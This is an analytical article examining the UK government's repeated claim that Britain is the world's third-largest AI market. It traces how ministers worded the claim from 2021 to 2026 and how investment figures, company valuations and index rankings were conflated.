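# The UK government's claim that Britain is the world's third-largest AI market

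## What ministers said, and what "third-largest AI market" could mean

Since 2021, British ministers have said that the United Kingdom ranks third in the world in artificial intelligence, behind the United States and China. Conservative ministers made the claim until their party lost office in July 2024, and Labour ministers have made it since. Peter Kyle made it most plainly on 13 January 2025, in his foreword to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which begins, "Today, Britain is the third largest AI market in the world." Kyle then headed the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI since February 2023.

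The sentence has no figure or footnote, and the text after it does little to show what Kyle was counting. A country's AI market, in the ordinary economic sense, is what buyers there spend on AI in a year, wherever the sellers are based. Kyle's next sentence was about sellers: Google DeepMind, the chip designer Arm and the self-driving company Wayve. Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, repeated the claim the same day in a foreword to the government's formal response to the plan, also without a source. A few lines earlier he had contrasted countries that make and export AI breakthroughs with countries that can only import them, and promised that Britain would be an exporter. That promise fits poorly with boasting about a large market, because imports count in full towards a market's size.

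### The wordings, 2021 to 2026

The earliest of these claims was a fairly exact one about investment. Ministers wrote in the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) that the UK had ranked third in 2020 for private investment into AI companies. The accompanying press release of 22 September, *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*, narrowed this to private venture capital, the money that specialised funds invest in young companies in return for shares. But in the same release Chris Philp, the technology minister, made a broader claim, putting Britain third "in the list of top countries for AI". He did not name the list, but he may have meant the Global AI Index of Tortoise Media, a British news company. Raconteur's *Will the new national strategy make the UK an AI superpower* reported that the index's December 2020 edition ranked the UK third, slightly ahead of Canada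 and South Korea.

What the UK was said to rank third in changed several times in 2023. On 29 March Michelle Donelan, Kyle's Conservative predecessor at DSIT, presented a white paper on AI regulation to the House of Commons. Her *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper* placed the UK third for AI research and development. On 7 June a UK government press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, described the country as "ranking third behind the US and China" in AI, without specifying what the ranking measured.

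Rishi Sunak, the Prime Minister, was in Washington that week, where a reporter asked him whether a midsize country could be a global player in AI. RSM UK's *Is the UK technology sector a global leader in artificial intelligence?* quotes his reply: "that midsize country happens to be a global leader in AI", with expertise and talent that few Western countries besides America could better. He gave no rank then, but on 12 June, in the *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), he said Britain had created 134 unicorns in a decade, "third in the world". Unicorns are private start-ups that investors value at one billion dollars or more. Sunak's figure covered all of technology, so a payments company counted the same as an AI laboratory.

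In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak said that Britain was "Third in the world for tech". Because the speech was about AI, a listener could easily miss that the ranking was for technology. Four days later, in the *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, Donelan said the country was "among the top three nations in the world for AI".

Sunak did not rank Britain third as an AI market in any of these remarks, so crediting him with the "third-largest market" claim is imprecise. The closest statement from his time in office is in the press release of 7 June, but this is official text rather than a quotation from him, and it does not use the word "market" for the ranking.

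His government used the phrase "UK AI market" in February 2024, but without ranking it. In the foreword to *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), Donelan cited a prediction that this market would pass $1 trillion by 2035, which a footnote credits to the US International Trade Administration. The document later ranks the UK third in the number of AI unicorns and start-ups, rather than in market size, citing Tortoise's index.

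By January 2025, the claim combined "third" with "market". On the day he published the plan, Kyle (2025) used the phrase twice in the Commons. The second time, he was answering Caroline Dinenage, a Conservative MP who was worried about artists' and writers' copyright. He told her that Britain had the second-largest creative industries market and the third-largest AI market, then called them "two great sectors". He seems to have used "market" and "sector" interchangeably. The Conservative spokesman, Alan Mak, said a Conservative government had "delivered the world's third largest AI market". The two front benches disagreed about who had earned the rank, but neither man asked what was being ranked.

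Kyle later left out the word "market". On 3 September, in *Peter Kyle's Mansion House Speech 2025*, he said, "We currently rank third for AI, after the US and China."

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, returned to something close to the 2021 wording. In February, his *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum* (2026) had given venture capital totals but no world ranking. On 30 March, in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the UK AI sector had attracted the third-highest private investment in AI in the world, and that the country produced the second-highest number of AI start-ups. He had been asked for a breakdown of the £100 billion of private investment that DSIT said the sector had attracted since 2024, and for the share going to British goods and services. He supplied neither, but explained that the £100 billion was money firms had pledged.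 Pledges are poor evidence for a ranking of money already invested, because firms may take many years to spend the money or never spend it.

In June 2026 Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, used "market" to mean something different again. In *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*, she called Britain "the third largest venture capital market in the world", a market in which funds buy shares in young companies of every kind, including AI companies. The next day Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, described the country's AI strengths at length in *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*. She claimed no world rank and compared British venture capital with that of France, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland combined.

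It is less clear whether ministers still used the claim in the second half of 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which announced a large AI package on 24 October, quotes the new Chancellor, John Healey, and Narayan, but neither mentions third place. Narayan's concern was that Britain could not rely entirely on technology built overseas. A news search found no minister using the phrase after June, but one search could miss a constituency speech or a written answer, so this is only weak evidence that ministers have stopped using the phrase.

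### Five things a country can be third in

Behind these wordings are at least five different quantities, and a country's place on one of them need not resemble its place on another.

Market and sector are the easiest terms to confuse. A country's AI market is what buyers there spend on AI. Its AI sector is the firms there that make or sell AI, and statisticians measure it by those firms' revenue, staff or output, including exports. For output they often use gross value added (GVA), the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they use up in producing it.

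Suppose a company in Leeds sells software that reads X-rays. It takes £100 million a year, of which £95 million comes from American hospitals and £5 million from the NHS. The company adds £100 million to the revenue of the British AI sector and only £5 million to the British AI market. Now suppose a bank in London pays a Californian company £40 million a year for the use of its AI models. The bank adds £40 million to the British market. It adds nothing to the British sector, unless the Californian company books some of that revenue through a London office. Leaving aside what AI firms sell to one another, the two quantities are related like this:

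AI market = sector revenue − exports + imports

If these were the only two transactions, the sector would be worth £100 million a year and the market £45 million (100 − 95 + 40). If the Leeds company doubled its American sales, the sector would grow by £95 million but the market would stay the same size. If the NHS replaced the Leeds software with an American product at the same price, the sector would shrink by £5 million and the market would again be unchanged.

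So a high rank for market size mainly indicates that a country has rich buyers who are keen on AI, and the country may make very little AI itself. Arm is a real example of the Leeds case. Kendall described its processor design as the most widely used in the world, found in almost every smartphone, so most of the devices that contain it are sure to be outside Britain. Arm's success is therefore good evidence about British firms but not about British spending. People in the industry worry about the opposite case. Koopman (2026), in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*, reported the fear in October that Britain would end up buying AI from others unless ministers put money into domestic firms. A country in that position could still have the world's third-largest AI market, and could even rise in the ranking.

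Private AI investment is the money, mostly venture capital, that private investors put into AI companies in a given period. If funds put £200 million into the Leeds company this year, this year's total rises by that amount, but the company may add nothing next year. Investors hope for later sales anywhere in the world, and they may invest long before the company has any. One example from Kendall's speech is Ineffable, a new AI company that had just raised $1.1 billion in a seed round, the earliest stage of outside funding.

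Counts of this kind also omit spending that matters for Britain. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, studied venture capital in 8,300 AI firms between 2012 and 2020, but its data left out what public companies spend on AI internally. That would exclude Google's spending on DeepMind, the first British success Kyle named.

A combined valuation is the sum of what investors think a country's AI companies are worth. If the funds' £200 million buys a tenth of the Leeds company, they are valuing the whole company at £2 billion, twenty times its yearly sales. That £2 billion is a stock, which stays in the total every year until someone puts a new price on the company. Adding it to yearly sales, or comparing it with them, makes no sense, but journalists and officials describe both as "worth so many billion". The June 2023 press release includes a valuation claim about technology as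 a whole, that the UK is one of only three countries whose tech industry is worth more than $1 trillion. Counting unicorns also relies on valuations, but it discards most of the information, since a start-up worth $1 billion counts the same as one worth $50 billion.

The last of the five is the composite index, such as Tortoise's, which ranks countries by adding up many weighted indicators, including research, talent, investment and computing power. A country's place depends on the weights and is not a quantity of anything. If the compilers gave more weight to research papers and less to computing power, a country could move up or down even if nothing in it had changed.

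Set against these definitions, the wordings fall out as follows.

| Date | Speaker or document | What Britain was third in | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2021 | UK government, AI strategy | Private investment into AI companies | Private AI investment |
| Sept 2021 | Chris Philp, in a UK government release | A "list of top countries for AI" | Probably a composite index |
| 29 March 2023 | Donelan | AI research and development | None of the five; a possible ingredient of an index |
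| 7 June 2023 | UK government release | AI | Not stated |
| 12 June 2023 | Sunak | Unicorns, all technology | A count that relies on valuations |
| 26 Oct 2023 | Sunak | "Tech" | Not stated |
| 30 Oct 2023 | Donelan | AI ("among the top three") | Not stated |
| 6 Feb 2024 | UK government, regulation paper | Number of AI unicorns and start-ups | A count, taken from a composite index |
| 13 Jan 2025 | Kyle, Starmer, Mak | AI market | AI market, if they meant the word strictly |
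| 3 Sept 2025 | Kyle | AI | Not stated |
| 30 March 2026 | Narayan | AI-related private investment | Private AI investment |
| June 2026 | Reeves | Venture capital, all industries | Private investment, but not AI alone |

Only the January 2025 wording is about the market. Kyle often illustrated it with British firms, so it is doubtful that he meant "market" strictly.

Other governments have since repeated the claim. In December 2025, New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade told exporters in *Opportunities in the UK's fast growing AI market* that the UK was the third-largest AI market, worth over £72 billion in 2024. The ministry then put "the sector" at more than 5,800 companies with over 86,000 staff. An exporter would want to know how much British customers spend on AI, but the summary doesn't make clear whether the £72 billion is what they spend, what British firms earn, or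 what investors think those firms are worth.

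## Market size: where the figures come from

The £72 billion figure that New Zealand's trade ministry quoted is a valuation of companies. British journalists who reported it in June 2024 ranked Britain fourth in the world, not third. American officials were using the phrase "third largest AI market" by early 2023, before the figure existed.

### From "investment" to "market"

The International Trade Administration, the part of the US Department of Commerce that helps American companies sell abroad, has published at least three versions of a short guide to British AI. None has a publication date, but the text gives good clues. The earliest seems to be *United Kingdom Artificial Intelligence Market*, which told exporters that a new British AI plan was "to be published this year", presumably the National AI Strategy of September 2021. A second version, with the same title, mentions policy papers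 from 2021 and 2022. The third, *United Kingdom Artificial Intelligence Market 2023* (2023), lists DSIT, which dates from February 2023, but treats the white paper on AI regulation as still to come. Donelan presented that white paper on 29 March, so the agency's staff probably wrote this version in the weeks between.

| Version | Britain's rank | Size of the market | Forecast for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
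| 2021 | Third "in terms of investment in AI" | No figure | AI adds $880bn to the UK economy |
| 2022 or soon after | "third largest AI market in the world" | Over $21bn | AI adds $1tn to the UK economy |
| Early 2023 | "third largest AI market in the world" | Over $21bn | The market itself grows to over $1tn |

In the first two versions, the rank immediately follows a sentence saying that British AI companies raised almost twice as much money as those in the rest of Europe combined. In 2021 the rank was also for investment. The International Trade Administration's second version kept the fundraising sentence almost unchanged but made the rank about market size, without giving evidence of what buyers in other countries spend. Most likely, somebody shortened an investment ranking and didn't notice that this changed its meaning. By 2023 the fundraising sentence, the last hint of where the rank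 came from, was gone too.

The agency may have had a separate source for the market ranking, or may have copied the phrase from another publication. It cited no source for it, and its editing was not especially careful, as the 2023 version misdates the National AI Strategy to 2022.

There is good reason to suspect that Kyle's department got the phrase from this agency. The footnote to Donelan's trillion-dollar forecast of February 2024 cited the International Trade Administration. Of the three versions, only the one from 2023 has the market itself passing $1 trillion, and its next sentence calls Britain "the third largest AI market in the world". DSIT officials had therefore probably read those words eleven months before Kyle used the same words in a DSIT document. This isn't proof, because Kyle cited no source and two people could arrive at such an ordinary phrase separately. British officials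 had also been quoting the investment ranking since 2021 and could have shortened it themselves.

### The $21 billion

The $21 billion probably started out as a British figure in pounds. *AI activity in UK businesses* (2022), a study by the consultancy Capital Economics for the ministry then in charge of digital policy, estimates that UK businesses spent £16.7 billion on AI technologies in 2020. At the average exchange rate for that year in the US tax authority's *Translating foreign currency into U.S. dollars*, this comes to $21.4 billion, or "over $21 billion". The American guide also repeats the study's adoption rates almost word for word: 68% of large companies, 34% of medium-sized ones and 15% of small ones. The agency that published the guide did not name the study, so the link is an inference.

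If the inference is right, the agency had good grounds for calling the $21 billion a market, since it measures what buyers in Britain spent. The measure is rough because it leaves out households and uses a broad definition of AI. Evans and Heimann (2022), who wrote the study, included hardware and "data management and analysis", which was the most common kind of AI among British firms. They counted wages separately. Businesses spent another £46 billion on staff who developed, ran or maintained AI, and including this would nearly quadruple the total. Evans and Heimann also warned readers to treat all their results as estimates, because they had modelled them from a survey and public statistics.

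The £16.7 billion figure covers only Britain, so it cannot be the source of the third-place ranking. The agency seems to have put an estimate of British spending from one source in the same paragraph as a ranking of investment from another. It also described 2020 spending as the market's current size, and did so again in 2023.

### The trillion-dollar forecast

The forecast for 2035 probably comes from *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK*, an independent review for the British government by Hall and Pesenti (2017). According to Digital Watch's *Report outlines recommendations for UK to advance in AI*, the review estimated that AI could raise annual growth in gross value added from 2.5% to 3.9%, adding $814 billion (£630 billion) to the economy by 2035.

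Hall and Pesenti took this estimate from another source. It is usually attributed to Accenture, an international consultancy that might well have worked in dollars. Silicon UK reported only that they had taken the number from an industrial green paper published that January. Both accounts could be true if the green paper was quoting Accenture.

The pound was stronger in 2021 than in 2017. At 2021's average rate, £630 billion was worth $867 billion, and at $1.40 to the pound it was worth about $880 billion, the figure in the first American guide. It looks as if someone converted the estimate from dollars to pounds in 2017 and someone else converted it back in 2021, and the change in the exchange rate added $66 billion to AI's expected benefit to Britain.

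Exchange rates cannot explain the next change, from $880 billion to $1 trillion. £630 billion would equal $1 trillion only if the pound were worth $1.59, but its yearly average never exceeded $1.38 between 2020 and 2024. The staff may have found a newer estimate or rounded up.

In 2023 the agency kept the trillion dollars but changed what it measured. What AI adds to an economy and what people spend on AI are different quantities. Take a bank that pays £40 million a year for AI models and, thanks to them, raises its own GVA by £100 million. The bank has added £100 million to the economy and £40 million to the AI market. Once the agency had made the trillion dollars the future size of the market, it implied a growth rate, which anyone can work out from the two figures:

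$21bn × (1 + g)¹² = $1,000bn, so g ≈ 0.38

To reach $1 trillion by 2035, the market would have to grow by about 38% every year from 2023. Capital Economics had expected spending on AI technologies to grow by 8.4% a year in its central scenario, reaching £83.5 billion in 2040. In its most optimistic scenario, spending reached £127 billion in 2040, or £583 billion with wages included. Even the £583 billion is well below $1 trillion, which was about £800 billion at 2023 exchange rates, and it comes five years later. Capital Economics was writing before ChatGPT, and AI spending may since have exceeded all its scenarios, so growth of 38% a year is not absurd. But there is no sign that anyone forecast that rate, which results from comparing an estimate of spending in 2023 with an estimate of economic benefit in 2035.

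Other websites then copied the pair of figures. Finder's *Artificial intelligence (AI) statistics and trends UK* puts the market at £16.6 billion in 2023 and £790.4 billion in 2035, which are the American figures converted at 79p to the dollar. The £16.6 billion is almost the same as the £16.7 billion that the $21 billion probably came from, but it is dated three years later. Finder also gives estimates of £31.6 billion for 2025 and £60 billion for 2027. Growth of 38% a year from £16.6 billion produces nearly the same numbers, so these look like interpolation rather than data.

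The article *Artificial intelligence industry in the United Kingdom* on Kris Yotam's wiki, copied from Wikipedia, gives the same numbers as the agency but in pounds instead of dollars. It values the market at "over £21 billion" and says it will pass £1 trillion by 2035. At 2023 exchange rates, the change of currency makes both figures about a quarter too large.

### The £72 billion

The £72 billion figure comes from Tech Nation, a British organisation that runs growth programmes for start-ups. UKTN's *UK AI sector worth £72bn* (2024), a news story about a Tech Nation report, gives the sector's value as $92 billion, or £72.3 billion, so the $92 billion sometimes quoted is the same estimate in dollars. Tech Nation (2024) used "combined market valuation" as its headline measure for British technology as a whole, so the AI figure is almost certainly a combined valuation too.

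UKTN's coverage of a Tech Nation report put the UK fourth in the world for AI investment, behind the US, China and Israel. Holyrood's *UK AI sector most valuable in Europe, new report reveals* covered the same report but seems to apply fourth place to the sector's value. Whichever is right, the £72.3 billion figure for the sector's value originally appeared alongside a ranking of fourth, not third. *Harnessing AI*, by the accountancy firm RSM UK, kept that pairing, giving the sector's worth as £72.3 billion and the British AI community's rank as fourth.

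The New Zealand ministry, MFAT, paired the rank with a different value, £72 billion. Its footnote links to the opening of Kyle's foreword, which gives the rank but no figure. MFAT, or a source it copied, had apparently combined Tech Nation's value with Kyle's rank. The City of London Corporation made the same combination, without a source, in *AI for Innovation* on The Global City, its website for investors: "Valued at £72bn, the UK AI market is the third largest globally."

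Tech Nation's report could have caused some of the confusion. According to ITPro's *Investment in UK's AI sector surged last year*, Tech Nation ranked the whole UK tech sector as the third most valuable in the world, so a hurried reader could have combined the AI sector's value with the tech sector's rank. The law firm CMS's *UK government AI spending* (2025) gives a slightly different value, £73.3 billion, but also ranks the UK third and again cites no source. A mistyped digit or a different exchange rate would explain the difference.

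### What DSIT's own study counted

DSIT has much better figures for the British AI sector, and they are much smaller than £72.3 billion. For the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*, the research firm Perspective Economics counted 5,862 firms with 86,139 staff, the figures that the New Zealand ministry rounded. In 2024 these firms had revenue of £23.9 billion, about a third of the £72.3 billion, and GVA of £11.8 billion, about a sixth.

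All three numbers could be right, because the £72.3 billion is a valuation and the other two are yearly totals. But the City of London Corporation lists the £11.8 billion that British AI firms add to the economy directly below its £72 billion "market". Readers who took "market" to mean yearly spending would conclude that British buyers spend six times that much on AI.

The study covers dedicated firms, which make most of their money from AI, and diversified firms, which sell it alongside other things. Dedicated firms brought in only £4.9 billion of the revenue, and diversified firms accounted for 96% of the increase since 2023. The total therefore depends heavily on how the researchers decide what share of a diversified firm's business is AI, and a slightly different rule could change it by billions. Revenue rose by 68% in a year, but the number of firms rose by 58%, so revenue per firm rose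 only from about £3.8 million to £4.1 million. Most of the growth came from counting more firms. Some of these will be new, but others may be older companies that have started selling AI or that the researchers had previously missed.

The £23.9 billion figure also doesn't show where Britain ranks. It measures the AI sector rather than the AI market, and ranking even the sector would require counting AI firms in Germany, Japan, Israel and elsewhere by the same rules. DSIT announced the results on 3 September 2025, the day Kyle told his Mansion House audience that Britain ranked third for AI. The government's press release, *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*, includes the £11.8 billion figure but no world ranking.

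### Valuations called markets

One source, Tech Nation's *UK AI Sector Spotlight* (2025), both ranks Britain third as an AI market and defines what it is counting. It put the British AI sector's "combined market valuation" at $230 billion in the first quarter of 2025, and called this the largest AI market in Europe and the third largest in the world, after the US and China. Tech Nation defines this figure as the sum of the valuations of AI companies founded since 1990, so it does not measure British spending. The report also came out too late to be Kyle's source in January.

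Arm alone was worth $118 billion, just over half of the $230 billion total. That total was 4% below a peak in 2024, which must have been about $240 billion, yet Tech Nation's estimate in June 2024 was $92 billion. Tech Nation must have changed what it counted, and adding Arm may explain most of the difference. Arm's $118 billion would bring the June estimate to $210 billion, $20 billion short of the later total. If the 2024 ranking was by value, Britain may have overtaken Israel mainly because Tech Nation started counting Arm as an AI company.

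The Startup Coalition, which represents British start-ups, reached a far lower total. Computer Weekly's *UK's AI plan of action needs to shift into overdrive* reported that the coalition's index of the 1,000 British AI firms that had raised the most private capital had a combined value of just over £45 billion (roughly $60 billion). Arm is publicly traded and so presumably isn't in the index. Its absence would explain about two-thirds of the gap between the two totals, and other listed companies may account for some of the rest. The two organisations also bought their data from different providers.

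Valuations can also change quickly. Greenberg's *AI Firms Account for A Third of UK Tech Sector's $1.6 Trillion* reports that Tech Nation's total had reached $518 billion by the first half of 2026, more than double the figure from about a year before. The least believable total is in Prolific North's *UK's Artificial Intelligence sector set to be worth £2.4 trillion*, which reports that the firm AI Industry Analytics valued British AI at £1.36 trillion and expected it to be the world's "third most valuable AI market" by 2027. Tech Nation had valued the entire British tech sector, including AI, at only $1.08 trillion in 2023.

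### Comparing what countries spend

Checking whether Britain is the third-largest AI market requires estimates of AI spending in many countries, all made in the same way. The data company Statista publishes market sizes by country. Its *Artificial Intelligence - United Kingdom* projected a British market of $6.03 billion for 2024 and an American one of $50.16 billion. That would make Britain's market about an eighth the size of America's, but whether it ranks third depends on how it compares with Japan, Germany, India and several others.

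Germany and Japan both have larger economies than Britain, so for its AI market to be bigger than theirs, Britain would have to spend a noticeably larger share of national income on AI than they do. This could well be true, since Britain's large banking, legal and business services industries buy a lot of software. But neither Kyle nor the International Trade Administration offered evidence for it.

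A ranking can't be pieced together from different publishers' figures, because their estimates for Britain alone vary so widely. For 2024, IMARC Group's *UK Artificial Intelligence Market* gives $3.3 billion and Market Research Future's *UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) Market* gives $15 billion. Fortune Business Insights' *U.K. Artificial Intelligence Market Size, Share & Industry Analysis* gives $53 billion, which is sixteen times IMARC's figure and more than Statista's figure for the United States. Even this is far below Tech Nation's $92 billion, which is one more reason to doubt that the £72 billion measures spending. IMARC, whose estimate is the lowest, also describes the British market as the third largest in the world.

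## Investment, start-ups and country indexes: where Britain does rank third

Britain's best claim to third place is in private AI investment. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, adds up private investment in each country's AI companies since 2013. Subtracting 2025 from those totals leaves $28 billion for Britain from 2013 to 2024, behind $471 billion for the United States and $119 billion for China. Canada was fourth with $15.3 billion and Israel fifth with $15.0 billion, so Britain attracted nearly twice as much as either.

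Britain was third again in 2025, with $5.9 billion. France came fourth with $4.4 billion, just ahead of Canada and India. Jain's *Billions Pour In as Investment in AI Hits New Highs* reports Stanford's finding that American companies attracted $109.1 billion in 2024, 12 times as much as Chinese companies and 24 times as much as British ones. That works out at about $9 billion for China and $4.5 billion for Britain.

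| Period | US | China | UK | UK as share of US | UK as share of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–24 | $471bn | $119bn | $28bn | 6% | 24% |
| 2024 | $109bn | about $9bn | about $4.5bn | 4% | about 50% |
| 2025 | $286bn | $12.4bn | $5.9bn | 2% | 48% |

On this evidence Narayan was right to tell Parliament in March 2026 that British AI had attracted the world's third-highest private investment. But Britain is far behind America. American investment grew by 160% in 2025 and British investment by only about 30%, so Britain's total fell to a fiftieth of America's. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round that year was larger than the $34 billion that all the British companies in Stanford's data had raised in thirteen years. Britain has gained on China, whose private investment was about four times Britain's over those thirteen years but only about twice as large in 2025.

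### How the method moves the investment rank

Stanford HAI takes its investment figures from Quid, a data company. The figures cover private financing, such as venture capital and private equity, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Other ways of counting could change the ranking, including Britain's place in it.

Over a decade, Britain has a comfortable lead over fourth place, but in 2025 France was only $1.5 billion behind. Investors made 28 AI deals worth more than $1 billion each that year, including a $2.3 billion round for Anysphere, the American company behind the coding assistant Cursor. A French deal of that size would have put France third. The country in fourth place also changes from year to year, and in 2023 it was Germany, according to Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*. A single deal can also help Britain.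 The $1.1 billion that Ineffable raised in 2026 is about a fifth of what British AI companies attracted in all of 2025.

Private investment made up $345 billion of the $582 billion in corporate AI investment that Quid recorded for 2025. The rest was mergers and acquisitions, purchases of minority stakes and public share offerings. A ranking that included all of these deals might look quite different below the top two. The United Arab Emirates, for example, was among the top three countries in 2023 for both minority stakes and public offerings in AI, but it ranks only fifteenth for private AI investment since 2013, with $4.2 billion.

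Quid also leaves out much Chinese state money. The Chinese government invests through "guidance funds", which try to make a profit while serving the state's priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, more than all the private investment in Chinese AI from 2013 to 2024. Adding the two gives roughly $300 billion, though this sum is crude because the periods differ and some deals may appear in both figures. Britain's total would then be about 9% of China's instead of 24%, but its rank would not change, since China is already ahead.

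Stanford's data credit an investment to the country of the company that receives it, so when a Californian fund buys a stake in a London start-up, the British total goes up. This suits Britain, which has many start-ups that foreigners want to invest in. A ranking by the investors' nationality would instead measure how much money each country's investors put into AI anywhere. It is harder to say which country a company belongs to when a foreign company buys the whole firm, as Google did with DeepMind in 2014. Quid's figures, like the OECD's, leave out what Google spends on DeepMind. A ranking that placed companies by their owners would treat DeepMind as American, so even if it included that spending, it would not credit it to Britain.

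Britain falls below third place when investment is measured per person. Since 2013 private investors have put roughly $490 into British AI companies for every person in the country, compared with about $780 in Sweden, $1,500 in Singapore, $1,800 in Israel and $2,200 in the United States. Ministers were talking about national totals, so this doesn't make them wrong, but it suggests that Britain ranks third partly because of the size of its population.

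### Second place, and the number of start-ups

Some reports in 2025 ranked Britain second, ahead of China, which was higher than ministers had usually claimed. They included RSM UK's analysis of AI deals and press accounts of government figures. If these rankings refer to money, they are hard to reconcile with Stanford's. To put Britain ahead in 2025, a database would have to omit more than half of the private investment that Quid found in China. That could happen, because Chinese deals may be harder to track from abroad, but Britain's second place would then be the result of incomplete data. The missing guidance funds make second place even less believable.

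Britain ranks higher when the ranking counts companies instead of dollars. Stanford HAI recorded 1,953 newly funded AI companies in the United States in 2025, 172 in Britain, 161 in China and 108 in India. These figures give decent support to Narayan's other claim of March 2026, that Britain produced the second-highest number of AI start-ups.

His claim is less secure than the one about investment. Britain led China by only 11 companies, and a slightly different funding minimum, or better coverage of Chinese firms with state backing, could easily reverse the order. The claim also depends on a single year's figures. Since 2013 China has had 1,766 newly funded AI companies and Britain 1,057, which puts Britain third, well ahead of Canada's 560.

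"Newly funded" is narrower than the everyday sense of "start-up". A company funded only by its founders would not count, and one founded in 2021 might first appear in the figures for 2025. The 5,862 AI firms in DSIT's sector study are more than five times the number that Stanford HAI counts as newly funded in Britain since 2013, partly because the study also covers diversified firms. Comparing the 5,862 with China's 1,766 therefore doesn't show that Britain has more AI companies.

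### How a composite index is built

When ministers said simply that Britain ranked third "for AI", they may have been relying on a composite index. The Global AI Vibrancy Tool is a useful example because Stanford publishes its weights. The 2024 release covered 36 countries and used 42 indicators grouped into eight pillars.

Fattorini and colleagues began by putting every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

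indicator score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

They then took a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar, and a weighted average of the eight pillars. To set the weights, four senior team members each proposed a weight for every item, and the team used the median. Research and development accounted for 28.6% of the total, the economy 22.9%, infrastructure 17.1%, and policy and governance 11.4%. The other four pillars made up the remaining 20%.

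The index's weights give private investment oddly little influence. It makes up 15.9% of the economy pillar, so it is worth at most 3.6 points out of 100 in the whole index (0.159 × 22.9). The United States had the highest investment in 2023, $67.2 billion, and got all 3.6. China had $7.8 billion, under an eighth of the American figure, and so earned only about 0.4 points. Britain had less investment than China, so it must have earned even less. Its strongest measure therefore added almost nothing to its score of 27.2, and doubling British investment would hardly have changed that score.

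A country could earn 4.4 points just for having a national AI strategy, more than the United States got for attracting the most private investment in the world.

Britain earned a good part of its score in similar ways. It had the most AI degree programmes taught in English and the most mentions of AI in parliamentary proceedings, each worth 2.6 points. Each was worth more than Britain's entire lead over India, which came fourth with 25.5 points, though removing both might not have reversed the order, because India will have scored something on them too. The team knew that counting English-language courses was unfair to other countries, and gave the education pillar a low weight partly for this reason.

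The team also calculated three narrower indexes from the same data, and Britain was third in none of them. India was third for innovation, behind the United States and China. Luxembourg was third for economic competitiveness, helped by the use of rates instead of totals for several indicators. Britain came second to the United States on policy, governance and public engagement, with 60.2 points to 63.1. Its third place overall in 2023 therefore owed a lot to how much the government and Parliament did and said about AI, including hosting the first international AI Safety Summit, and rather less to British industry.

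There is a case for counting laws and political attention, since both affect how a country develops AI, and investment alone would be a poor guide to its research or skills. But someone who hears "third in AI" probably isn't thinking of parliamentary mentions. Fattorini and colleagues advised readers to treat positions below the top few with some flexibility. About 30 points separated the United States from China, while only 9 separated Britain in third place from Singapore in tenth.

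### Britain's place in two indexes since 2020

Britain has been third in both of the best-known indexes, Stanford's and Tortoise's, and has lost the place in both.

| Index | Edition | Third place | Britain's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tortoise | 2020 | UK | 3rd |
| Tortoise | 2023 | Singapore | 4th |
| Tortoise | 2024 | Singapore | 4th |
| Tortoise and the Observer | 2025 | Singapore | 4th |
| Stanford | 2024 (data for 2023) | UK | 3rd |
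| Stanford | 2025 (data for 2024) | India | 5th |

Stanford's next release came out on 24 November 2025. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* (2025) gives the scores as 78.6 for the United States, 37.0 for China, 21.6 for India, 17.2 for South Korea and 16.6 for Britain. Britain was 0.6 points behind fourth place and 5 points behind third.

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to 2024 and also revised and trimmed the set of indicators. These revisions lowered Britain's rank for 2023 from third, its place in the earlier release, to sixth. Eastern Eye's *India ranks third in Stanford's global AI rankings* reports that Britain then rose to fifth for 2024, so it is misleading to say that Britain fell from third to fifth in a year. India went from fourth to seventh for 2023 under the new method, then rose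 to third for 2024.

When Peter Kyle wrote his foreword in January 2025, and when he said at the Mansion House that September that Britain ranked third for AI, Stanford's latest ranking did have Britain third. The ranking covered general AI activity and had no indicator for what a country's buyers spend on AI, so it could not have supported a claim about the AI market. But until November 2025 it was a respectable source for the vaguer claim that Britain ranked third for AI. Stanford HAI plans to update the ranking by the end of 2026, so the order may soon change again.

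Britain lost third place earlier in Tortoise's Global AI Index. It had ranked third from the first edition in 2019 until 2023, when *UK ranks fourth in Global AI index*, published by Government Transformation, reported that it had dropped to fourth. That year it ranked fifth for talent, research and commercial activity. Its worst result was 40th of 62 countries for operating environment, which covers such things as legislation and public trust. In February 2024, Donelan's regulation paper cited Tortoise to show that Britain was third for AI unicorns and start-ups, although the overall index ranked Britain fourth by then.

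Singapore overtook Britain. Raconteur's *The race for AI supremacy* gives the 2024 scores as 100 for the United States, 54 for China, 32 for Singapore, 30 for Britain and 28 for France. About 75% of a country's Tortoise score comes from scale, meaning its total AI activity, and about 25% from intensity, meaning that activity relative to its population or economy. Singapore, with about six million people, had the top intensity score of 100.

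A quarter of 100 is 25, so intensity probably accounts for most of Singapore's 32 points. Britain was only 2 points behind, and a somewhat lower weight for intensity would probably have kept it in third place. An investor looking for many AI companies would care mostly about scale, on which Britain is very likely ahead. Intensity matters more when judging how well a government has used what it has, and for that purpose Singapore has the better claim to third place.

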